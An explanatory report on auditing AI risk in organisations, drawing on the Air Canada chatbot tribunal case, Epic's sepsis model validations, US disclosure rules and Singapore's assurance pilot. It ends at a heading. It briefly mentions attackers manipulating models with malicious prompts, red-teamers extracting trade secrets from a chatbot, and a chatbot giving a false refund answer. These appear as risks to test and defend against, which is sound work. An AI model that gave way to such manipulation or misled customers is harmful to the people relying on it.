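# Translating AI capabilities into institutional and societal risk that organisations can audit

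## How a capability becomes a risk to an organisation and to society

In an organisation, AI risk assessment means deciding whether an AI system is safe enough for a particular use and showing the reasons to outsiders such as auditors, regulators and insurers. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, and the developer, often the deployer's supplier, is the organisation that built the model or product. Most of the evidence a deployer receives is about capability, meaning what a system can do under test conditions, and is usually a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. But the deployer needs to know how often the system will fail in the deployer's own work, what losses a failure will cause and who will bear them. A Canadian small-claims case includes every step from the capability to the loss.

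Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. When Moffatt asked about reduced bereavement fares, the site's support chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page on the airline's site with the opposite rule, that no one could claim after travelling. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied for the refund within the week and spent the winter exchanging emails with the airline. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$812.02 in damages, interest and tribunal fees.

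Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers did not have to check one part of it against another.

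Six links connect what the chatbot could do with what the airline paid. The capability was answering questions in ordinary language. The behaviour in context was how the chatbot used that capability in its deployment context, which means the task, users, data, connected tools, procedures and human checks around it. Here the chatbot was on the airline's website, alongside its policy pages, answering customers who were about to spend money. The failure was one wrong statement about one policy. Exposure means that someone was in a position to be hurt by the failure, as Moffatt was by reading the answer and buying tickets because of it. Harm is the resulting damage, here the difference between the price Moffatt paid and the reduced price, which the tribunal put at C$650.88. Loss is what the harm cost the airline, here C$812.02 plus staff time.

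The chain can break at any step, and a benchmark score is evidence about only the first. If Moffatt had followed the chatbot's link and read the policy page, the chatbot's failure would have caused no harm. If Moffatt had given up after the first few emails, the harm would not have led to an order to pay.

### Putting a number on it

*Framing Risk* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how serious its consequences would be. If the event has a known cost, the simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, which gives the expected loss. *Framing Risk* is a chapter of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, a general guide for organisations. In December, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that replaces "AI" with "super intelligence" in the title.

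Take an airline with a chatbot like Air Canada's. All the figures here are invented, except that the cost per case is close to what Moffatt's case cost. Customers hold 200,000 chats a year, 2% of them about refunds. The chatbot answers 3% of the refund questions wrongly, customers act on 40% of the wrong answers, and each such case costs C$800:

200,000 × 0.02 × 0.03 × 0.40 × C$800 = C$38,400 a year

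That is 4,000 refund questions, 120 wrong answers and 48 cases. We can keep the model and its error rate the same and change one thing about its surroundings at a time.

| Change in the deployment context | Wrong answers | Cases | Cost per case | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 48 | C$800 | C$38,400 |
| Staff confirm refund answers before the customer pays, so that only 5% of errors take effect | 120 | 6 | C$800 | C$4,800 |
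| The chatbot issues refunds itself, so that every error takes effect | 120 | 120 | C$800 | C$96,000 |
| Flight disruption raises refund questions from 2% to 10% of chats | 600 | 240 | C$800 | C$192,000 |
| The chatbot serves group bookings, with ten times the money at stake | 120 | 48 | C$8,000 | C$384,000 |

The largest total is eighty times the smallest, and no benchmark would show the difference. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, using the example of a model that occasionally writes false summaries. Its error rate may hardly matter to someone summarising a film review for personal use but may matter a great deal to someone summarising a legal contract.

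The staff check in the second row is a control, a measure that makes a failure less likely or less damaging. The C$4,800 that remains is the residual risk. The table leaves out the staff's wages, which belong in the comparison, and how often people would have made the same mistake. NIST says this human baseline is hard to establish because people and AI systems do a job differently, but it can change the decision. If the airline's telephone staff misstate the refund rule 2% of the time, the chatbot adds only 40 wrong answers to those the staff would have given anyway, which comes to 16 cases and C$12,800.

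### What the total hides

Very different patterns of loss can have the same expected loss, because it is an average. The calculation above suits errors that occur independently of one another. The airline would then see between 34 and 62 cases in nearly every year, and could budget for them. Suppose instead that the chatbot is right about refunds in most years, but each year brings a 3% chance of a fault, such as an outdated policy page, that makes every refund answer wrong until the year ends. The expected loss is still C$38,400, but the airline would go many years without any loss and then have 1,600 cases in one year, costing C$1.28 million. This second pattern is more likely with software than with human staff, because every customer talks to the same system.

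Rare large losses are even harder to estimate. A 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a C$20 million data leak adds C$20,000 to the average yearly loss, more than 1.5 times the amount from all the refund errors, yet the airline could operate for decades without seeing a leak. If testers run 1,000 chats and find no leak, the result is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of about 3 in 1,000, or 600 leaks over 200,000 chats. NIST warns that failure to measure a risk does not show that it is either low or high.

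The total also assumes that the airline pays for every case, but most customers never take a company to a tribunal. Suppose that one in four of the 48 customers complains and wins. The airline pays C$9,600, and the other 36 customers lose C$28,800, which does not appear in the airline's accounts. In Moffatt's case, the airline did not tell the customer that it had noted the chatbot's error until it received a screenshot, and the decision contains no count of other customers who read the same advice.

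Institutional risk is the risk of loss to the deployer, through payments, legal liability or interrupted service. Societal risk is the risk of harm to people outside the organisation, or to systems that many organisations share. Some errors harm customers but benefit the deployer. If the chatbot wrongly tells customers that they have no claim, they lose money and the airline keeps it. Other errors harm the deployer more than the public, as when a chatbot swears at a customer and the company gets a week of bad press. NIST points out that the people a system harms are not always its direct users.

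Organisations tend to measure the institutional part of a risk because its costs appear on invoices. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025), Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research proposed ranking risks by multiplying an event's undesirability by its probability, much like the method above. Wallach observed that people usually measure what is easy to measure, and argued that a little information about a potentially significant risk is far better than none.

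A failure mode is a specific way a system can go wrong. The six below recur across very different uses of AI, and each can create risks to both the organisation and society.

| Failure mode | Institutional risk | Societal harm |
|---|---|---|
| False answer | Refunds, damages, time spent on complaints | People overpay, miss a deadline or give up money that was due to them |
| Biased ranking of applicants or claimants | Discrimination claims, fines, good applicants turned away | Members of one group lose jobs, loans or benefits, across a whole market if many organisations use the same tool |
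| Data leak | Penalties, the cost of notifying customers, lost contracts | Fraud against the people in the records, or exposure of their health or debts |
| Unauthorised action | Deleted records, wrong payments, halted service | Customers and partners lose data or services that they depend on |
| Manipulation by an attacker | Theft, ransom, the cost of investigation and repair | Attackers reach the system's users, or other organisations connected to it |
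| Changed behaviour after an update | Old test results no longer apply, and errors return that staff thought they had fixed | Many organisations with the same supplier acquire the same fault on the same day |

How much each row matters depends on how the model is used. For example, attackers have repeatedly manipulated models with malicious prompts, but Piorkowski and colleagues judge the danger less important where an organisation runs the model only internally and controls who may use it. Manipulation matters more for AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps and can act through software tools, because a successful attacker gains the use of those tools. NIST (2026) published a draft catalogue of attacks on such systems in November. Banks must also fit all six rows into the risk categories they already report on, and the OCC (2026), which regulates US national banks, has written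 a framework for examiners who evaluate banks' use of AI.

### Why a benchmark score is not a failure rate

The 3% in the airline's estimate needs a source. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives good reasons not to derive it by subtracting a model's 97% benchmark score from 100%.

The Google team wrote 544 short questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants that test the same skill. Eighteen models answered each question six times. On a single try, the best five were right 96% to 98% of the time. The team then used the six runs to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. The same five models averaged 86% on that measure. Small differences between models also widened.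 Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points when every answer in the family had to be right.

The airline's actual failure rate may be neither 3% nor 14%. The exam includes only questions that at least one model in a trial panel had got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail at everyday requests. Errors of visual perception also made up 73% of the wrong answers, whereas a refund chatbot mostly reads text. But the exam could also understate failures, because refund questions depend on a particular company's rules, which no general exam covers. Results also vary with a model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score fell from 80.5% to 63.1% when it was set to reason less, which a deployer might choose to do to save money. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of AI safety research priorities,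 attributes the difficulty with standard capability tests to research benchmarks failing to capture real-world complexity.

The pattern of errors is probably more useful to a risk officer than the scores. GPT-6.2 Astra has a single-try error rate of 2.2%. If its errors fell at random, it would give sixteen answers without an error about 70% of the time. It did so 92% of the time because its errors are concentrated in a few questions. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs. Such an error on a refund question would reach every customer who asked it, which is the C$1.28 million pattern rather than the C$38,400 one.

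Models from different suppliers also failed the same questions. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though they mostly answered the other three correctly. Using a second model to check the first may therefore protect a deployer less than it expects, and organisations that share no supplier could still fail together.

Even a relevant score can go out of date when the deployer has changed nothing. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their exam, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the models in their trial panel, and routed requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Anyone still relying on tests of the older model would have had evidence about a system they no longer used.

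### Who checks the number, and what makes it checkable

The better source for the 3% is a sample of the airline's own chats, marked against its own refund policy. Who marks the sample matters, because the people who want the chatbot have an interest in a low figure. Large organisations often divide the work into three roles, roughly following the Three Lines Model in the *Statements of Position* of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which published a revised model in July 2026. According to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), the revision keeps the core structure, in which management owns the risk, risk specialists advise and challenge management, and internal audit gives independent assurance without taking management decisions.

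At the airline, the business owner might be the head of customer service, who runs the chatbot, writes the estimate and pays for the controls. A risk officer asks where the 40% came from and what happens in a week of cancelled flights. The estimate then goes into a risk register, a running list of risks. In *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft guide for NIST, Witte (2026) uses such registers as input to the enterprise-wide risk profile. The aim is to state technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can weigh them against other risks (NIST, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment*, 2026).

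Internal audit checks whether the other two roles did their work properly, and reports to the board. According to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), the chief risk officer reports how much risk there is, and the head of audit tells the board how far to trust that report. This arrangement can still miss risks to society, which risk and audit teams at big technology companies often neglect, according to *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). At the airline, the people in all three roles could do their jobs well but consider only the C$9,600 and overlook the societal risks.

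An auditor cannot check the claim "our chatbot is accurate on refunds". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) asks an organisation to state which policy a claim refers to, how much the claim covers, which records could prove or disprove it and who produces those records. The organisation must also decide in advance how the claim will be judged. In practice, it needs a criterion, retained evidence, a repeatable procedure and an independent checker. The airline could claim instead that, in a random sample of 400 refund chats from January to March, no more than 12 answers contradicted the refund policy in force on the day. It would have to keep the chats, the dated policy and a record of which version of the chatbot was running, and document how it drew the sample so that someone else could draw it again.

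Even then, the estimate is imprecise. Twelve errors in 400 is 3%, but with a sample of that size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.7% to 5.2%, which means an annual loss between C$22,000 and C$66,000. Quantitative risk models account for this by using a range for every factor throughout the calculation.

Each of the four requirements is harder to meet than it sounds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds no accepted set of criteria detailed enough for the most advanced systems. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors at least settle the system's boundary, the operating conditions and the decision criteria before choosing a test, so that they can't pick one that favours the result they want. Auditors also need to check the evidence itself. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes that they first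 judge whether the documents would satisfy the criteria if true, and then investigate whether they are true. A log is weak evidence if its owner can edit it undetected, and *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes that the UK government's risk toolkit for public-sector AI requires logging but no protection against tampering. Independence is the scarcest of the four. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of how AI systems fit together with their surroundings, found that most had no external, independent auditor and that over 66% were concepts or proposals.

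Records did much to decide Moffatt's case. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada gave the Civil Resolution Tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, no copy of the contract terms it relied on and no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. Rivers rejected the contract defence because the airline had not provided the contract, and accepted Moffatt's fare figure of C$380 each way. The decision prints its inputs, so readers can check the damages. Rivers made two errors of C$10, both in the airline's favour. The two tickets cost C$794.98 and C$845.38, a total of C$1,640.36, but Rivers used C$1,630.36. The reduced outbound price should have been C$464.23, made up of a C$380 fare, C$62.12 in charges and C$22.11 in tax, but Rivers used C$474.23. On the decision's own inputs, the damages should have been C$670.88, which is C$20 more than Rivers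 awarded.

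## The Epic sepsis alert: what a deployer needs to know from a supplier

Many hospitals switch on a prediction tool after seeing only the supplier's account of how well it works. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common with tools that predict sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals have sepsis. Doctors often can't be sure a patient has it while it is developing, so an early warning could save lives.

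Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals, released a sepsis warning called the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model uses data in the patient's record, including orders for antibiotics, to calculate a score from 0 to 100. It updates the score every 15 minutes, and the software alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

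Epic's documentation put the model's AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUC of 1. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) likens an AUC of 0.5 to a coin flip.

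### An outside test at one hospital

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's medical centre, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, which means the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it about 63% of the time. Epic's figures implied that it would do so at least 75% of the time.

An AUC summarises performance across every possible threshold, so it doesn't show how many patients a hospital will miss or how many alerts its staff will face. For that we need the counts at one threshold, which at Michigan was 6.

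| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the alert catches. The Epic alert caught 843 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 33%, and missed 1,709. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. Here it was 843 of 6,971, or 12%, which is about seven false alerts for each true one. The model alerted on 18% of all stays.

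Healthcare Innovation reported that staff would have to evaluate 15 patients to find one with sepsis. The counts give just over 8, which agrees with the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. That figure applies only if staff respond just to a patient's first alert. If they evaluated the patient every time the score passed the threshold, they would need 109 evaluations to find one case of sepsis in the next four hours.

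Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. Suppose a hospital used the same model with the same sensitivity and rate of false alarms, but only 2% of its patients had sepsis instead of Michigan's 6.6%. Fewer than 4% of its alerts would be right, or about 25 false alerts for each true one.

The 843 true alerts also overstate what the hospital would have gained, because doctors had treated most of those patients promptly. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics by three hours after the sepsis began. An alert could have helped these patients most, but just one alert in 38 was for one of them. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the patients the model missed still got timely antibiotics, so roughly 680 did not. The model therefore flagged about a fifth of the patients whose treatment was late.

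### Why the supplier's figure was higher

Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that hospitals and departments bill differently, so the codes are a poor guide to who has sepsis. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The two sides had therefore defined sepsis differently, and Singh did not accuse Epic of getting its analysis wrong.

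They also disagreed about when sepsis starts. Epic had dated it from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. But a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, and the model counts the order as a warning sign, so it can appear accurate by flagging patients whose doctors already suspect infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital. They kept the model and the threshold of 6 and changed only which scores they counted.

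| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores from before the first sign that doctors were testing for sepsis or treating it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A salesperson could accurately quote 0.87 and a critic 0.47 for the same product at the same hospital. The last row matters most to a hospital hoping for early warning, and there the model did slightly worse than chance. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Part of the fall in accuracy may be because the record contains less data early in a stay, which would limit any model.

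Patients also differ between hospitals. Epic built the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and Michigan was not one of them. Patel and colleagues list results for nine other hospitals, with AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72. About 12% of patients had sepsis at the two hospitals where the model had the lowest AUCs, compared with 4% to 5% at the two where it had the highest. Hospitals with the most sepsis have the most to gain from a good alert, but this one ranked their patients little better than chance.

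Epic objected mainly to the threshold. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports a statement in which the company called 6 a low value, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and recommended a higher one for ward doctors and nurses. But according to Kamran and colleagues, 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic itself suggested. The threshold also can't explain the gap in AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on any threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but it would also have missed more cases than the two-thirds already missed at 6.

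Epic had a stronger argument about tuning. *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021) explains that predictive models need analysis and adjustment in each clinical setting, and that every Epic customer had a tool for checking the sepsis model on its own patients. The company also pointed to Prisma Health in South Carolina, where a study of 11,500 patients associated the system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. A model that ranks patients poorly may still do some good if a hospital has organised a quick response to its alerts. However, if a model needs local tuning before it works, the AUC in the supplier's documentation is not a forecast of how it will perform at the next hospital.

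### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters for this. Danielle Currey and Yasir Tarabichi published the first outside validation in 2025, in emergency care, and both then worked on the much larger study by Wong and colleagues. That study covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had adjusted the model to their own patients before using it.

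The new version outperformed the old one at every site and threshold. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, and this time Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were consistent with the results. To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues used the threshold at each site that caught 60% of the cases the model could score. The rows on false alerts and on all cases caught are calculated from their figures.

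| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of scored cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6.7 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Sepsis cases with no usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of all sepsis cases caught | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

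Epic's AUC was accurate, but a hospital could not have used it to work out the figures in its own column. If Emory had used Michigan's threshold of 14, it would have had far more alerts than it needed to catch 60% of cases. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed patients it could have caught. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a larger share of Oregon's alerts were correct because sepsis was three times as common at Oregon.

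The row on missing scores comes from a limitation that Epic had flagged. During the first hour, the model's scores are unreliable for a patient without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. At Michigan, that was 30% of the sepsis cases. The headline sensitivity of 60% applies to the other 70%, so the model caught 42% of all cases.

This evidence has two gaps. The study's definition of sepsis required an order for cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis every doctor missed was counted as not having it. Wong and colleagues also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

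Epic's documentation was optimistic for at least one tool besides the sepsis model. Patel and colleagues pooled 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools and found an AUC of 0.76 for the end-of-life index, against Epic's 0.89. The index that predicts sudden deterioration had an AUC of 0.79, almost the same as Epic's 0.80. A buyer who saw only Epic's figures could not have known which of them outside researchers would reproduce.

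### The rule that made suppliers disclose

For a time, US regulation gave buyers more than performance figures. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies patient-record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, a rule called HTI-1 required suppliers of certified software to give users a set of "source attributes" for each predictive tool. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them: who developed and funded the tool, its output, its intended and unsuitable uses, descriptions of the training and test data, and whether it uses demographic or social data about the patient. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule's repeal, puts the total at 31, including how the developer had validated the tool, how well it performed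 and how the developer would monitor it. Suppliers also had to carry out risk management for these tools.

This would probably have helped a hospital considering the first sepsis model, up to a point. A description of the training data and validation should have led a careful buyer to notice the three health systems and the billing codes, and to ask the right questions about them. It would not have given the buyer a positive predictive value for the hospital's own wards.

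In December 2025, ONC proposed dropping the source attributes as part of a plan to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria. The final rule, HTI-5, came out on October 26, 2026. It removes only 14 criteria and revises seven, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). But it still ends the duties to provide the source attributes and to manage the risks of predictive tools, effective December 28, 2026.

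ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for a federal rule against discrimination. According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness in its proposal. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule, adds that developers will have more time for what hospitals and doctors need, and that easier certification will bring more competitors into the market. The government estimates savings of $1.55 billion from the whole rule, not only from the part on source attributes.

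Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed removing them. Some commenters argued that the real readers had always been the hospital staff responsible for buying tools, governing their use and keeping patients safe, rather than bedside clinicians. Many of these tools also fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which leaves only the discrimination rule to cover them.

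The opponents seem right about the readers. A doctor on a night shift has no use for a description of training data, but the committee that chooses the threshold does, and evidence about the doctor's habits is weak evidence about the committee's. ONC's doubts about whether the attributes are useful are harder to dismiss, because the attributes will have been in force for less than two years and a hospital could have received all 31 and still used the wrong threshold.

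From the end of December, a hospital will have to ask for the same information in its purchase contract. Large hospital groups can probably get it, but small ones may not be able to. Bank supervisors, by contrast, have rules about what a bank must know about its suppliers.

### What developers of general-purpose models disclose

The sepsis model does only one task, so its supplier can at least state an error rate. Developers of general-purpose language models don't know which of thousands of possible tasks a customer will choose, so they tend to describe the model but disclose little about how often it fails.

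The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act. It includes a Model Documentation Form, part of which is only for regulators and part for companies that build products on the model. Those companies get the release date, the licence, the intended and prohibited uses, the kinds of input and output, the technical requirements for integration, and the types and origins of the training data. They can request further information, which the developer should normally provide within 14 days. The form overlaps a good deal with the HTI-1 attributes, but it has no field for error rates. It also gives a hospital that buys a finished note-taking assistant no right to information from the model's developer, because the hospital is not the company building the product.

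Developers who publish their models for anyone to download usually attach a model card, a short document on the model's purpose, training and performance. *RiskRAG* (2025) reports that only 14% of model cards mention risks, and that 96% of those copy text from a small set of other cards. By those figures, fewer than 1% of model cards contain a discussion of risk written for the model they describe.

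*RiskRAG* describes a tool that searches 450,000 model cards and 600 real incidents, then drafts a report listing the risks of each likely use of a model and ways to reduce them. In a preliminary study, 50 developers preferred these reports to standard model cards. In a larger study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals had to select a model for a specific application, and the reports led them to choose more carefully. This is useful for a buyer comparing models. But because the reports draw on what has gone wrong elsewhere, a buyer can use them to decide which failures to test for, not to estimate how often the model in question will produce them.

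Outsiders have recently gained a closer view of AI developers. In *An update on independent evaluators*, from October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the proposal from January 2026, would go further, with four levels of assurance that range from a time-limited audit to continuous verification meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive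 the auditor.

Embedded evaluators give a deployer a better reason to believe or doubt what a developer says about its own safety work, which no customer could check alone. If an evaluator reports that a developer skipped a test it claimed to have run, every customer should want to know. But the evaluators examine the developer's models and practices. They don't see the hospital's patients, its alert threshold or the nurse who has already dismissed six alerts that night. The deployer therefore has to run its own tests to find the error rate in actual use. Patel and colleagues recommend that hospitals first run a new tool silently, recording its alerts without showing them to staff.

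### What to ask the supplier for

With good information from the supplier, the deployer can run that local test with less work and knows what to check. The sepsis case supports seven requests, which a deployer can write into the contract.

- Intended use, including who should receive the output and what they should do with it. Epic considered a threshold of 6 reasonable for a rapid response team and too low for ward staff. A hospital needs to hear that before it configures the alert, not after someone publishes the results.
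- The test population, together with the definition of what the tool predicts. The supplier should state which sites and years the data came from, how it decided who had the condition, and which predictions it counted. In the work of Kamran and colleagues, the last of these alone moved the AUC from 0.87 to 0.47.
- Error rates at several thresholds and for separate groups of people. With sensitivity and positive predictive value at each threshold, a hospital can estimate missed patients and staff time, which it can't do from an AUC. The groups should include clinical ones. Wong and colleagues found no major disparity by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond what differing rates of sepsis would explain, but the model probably works better for infections that patients bring with them than for those that begin in hospital.
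- Known failures. Because Epic disclosed the problem with the first hour, a hospital can order blood counts sooner or have nurses screen new patients until a usable score arrives.
- Notice of version changes, before they take effect. Epic suggested thresholds of 5 to 8 for the first sepsis model, while the second needed 14 to 37 to catch 60% of scored cases. A hospital that changed version and kept its old setting of 6 would bury its staff in alerts.
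- Logs of what the tool produced, which version produced it and what staff then did. Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted approval for treatments shows their worth. In Texas, Nonalgorithmic reports, the AI approved 62% of requests and the figure rose to 84% after human review, so reviewers overturned more than half of the AI's non-approvals. Nobody could have calculated that without a record of both decisions.
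- Incident notices, meaning prompt word of serious failures that other customers have found. The first sepsis model went on sale in 2018, and many hospitals learned of its weaknesses from a journal article in 2021. Any of them could have had the same problem, and the supplier was the only party in contact with them all.

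## Singapore's assurance pilot: testing the application instead of the model

Even a deployer with good information from its supplier has to test the system in its own setting, and few organisations have much practice at this. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which ran from February to May 2025, let them learn on real products. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, paired 17 organisations that used or sold AI applications with 16 outside firms that specialise in AI testing.

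According to the main report on the pilot, AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025), 16 of the 17 applications were already live, though seven of those were in a trial version or open only to selected users. Twelve applications were for an organisation's own staff, and five for customers or the public. In 12 of the 17, a person took part in the work, for example by reviewing a draft before it went out. The organisers required the testing firm to be independent of whoever had built or deployed the application, and to test the whole application.

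The last condition was the point of the pilot. Most work on AI testing concerns the safety of the underlying model, such as whether it will produce hateful text or help with a crime. The organisers argued that a model could do well on such tests and still be part of an unreliable product, because applications differ in how much error they can tolerate and connect the model to other software that can also fail. A hospital, for example, can tolerate far fewer invented facts than an internal helpdesk can. Changi Airport's chatbot, AskMax, filters each question, searches a store of airport information, has a language model write an answer from what it finds, and checks the answer before sending it. If the search returns the wrong page, the traveller gets a wrong answer even though the model worked correctly. The filters can also stop a harmful answer from the model, so testing only the model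 can make the product look better or worse than it is.

### Four choices

Each deployer and its tester had to choose the risks to test, a metric for each, the test data, and an evaluator (the person or program that marks the output).

Inaccuracy was the most common concern, cited for 15 applications. Breaches of rules specific to the use and unsafe content were cited for nine each, damage to reputation and unfair bias for five each, and security and improper disclosure of data for three each. Deployers did not have time to test everything they considered a high priority. Some narrowed down a long published list of AI risks, which makes their choice of risks easier to defend to a regulator. Others asked what would hurt their users most, which was quicker. Fourtitude, which makes a chatbot for public services in Malaysia, worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities. CheckMate,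 which runs a scam-checking service, worried that fraudsters would trick it into calling their messages genuine.

The metric has to make the risk countable, and metrics with similar names can measure different things. A "faithfulness" score may count the statements that the source material supports, or the statements that it doesn't contradict. If a chatbot tells a traveller that a lounge has showers and the airport's pages don't mention showers, the statement passes only under the second definition. For unfair bias, one tester used impact ratios, the measure in New York City's hiring law.

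Testers obtained their data in four ways, and many combined them.

| Method | Applications | What the tester does | Example from the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 10 | Generates realistic but unusual cases | Resaro added errors and gaps to 100 ordinary queries for an anti-money-laundering assistant |
| Purpose-built data | 9 | Assembles a fixed test set for this application | Verify AI had a model write questions from the document behind a road-safety chatbot |
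| Red teaming | 7 | Deliberately tries to make the application fail | Vulcan tried to extract trade secrets from a manufacturer's internal chatbot |
| Benchmarks | 5 | Runs a standard set of tests | Parasoft checked AI-rewritten code against its usual security rules |

Benchmarks came last because they suit risks that are much the same everywhere, such as toxic language, and not questions about a company's own documents. But 13 of the 17 pairs reported difficulty making suitable data.

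People marked the output of 14 applications, and language models marked the output of 13. These totals come from the foundation's table, which is used here because it lists the applications one by one; the accompanying text reverses the two numbers. Testers also used fixed rules to evaluate nine applications, statistical measures of similarity between texts for five, and smaller models for four.

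Most testers ran only a few hundred cases, which is too few to find rare failures. In a guest article in the foundation's report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that a tester needs about 10,000 prompts to have 99.99% confidence of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. The correct figure is about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, a tester would have only a 63% chance of seeing the failure at all.

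### A hospital's report summaries

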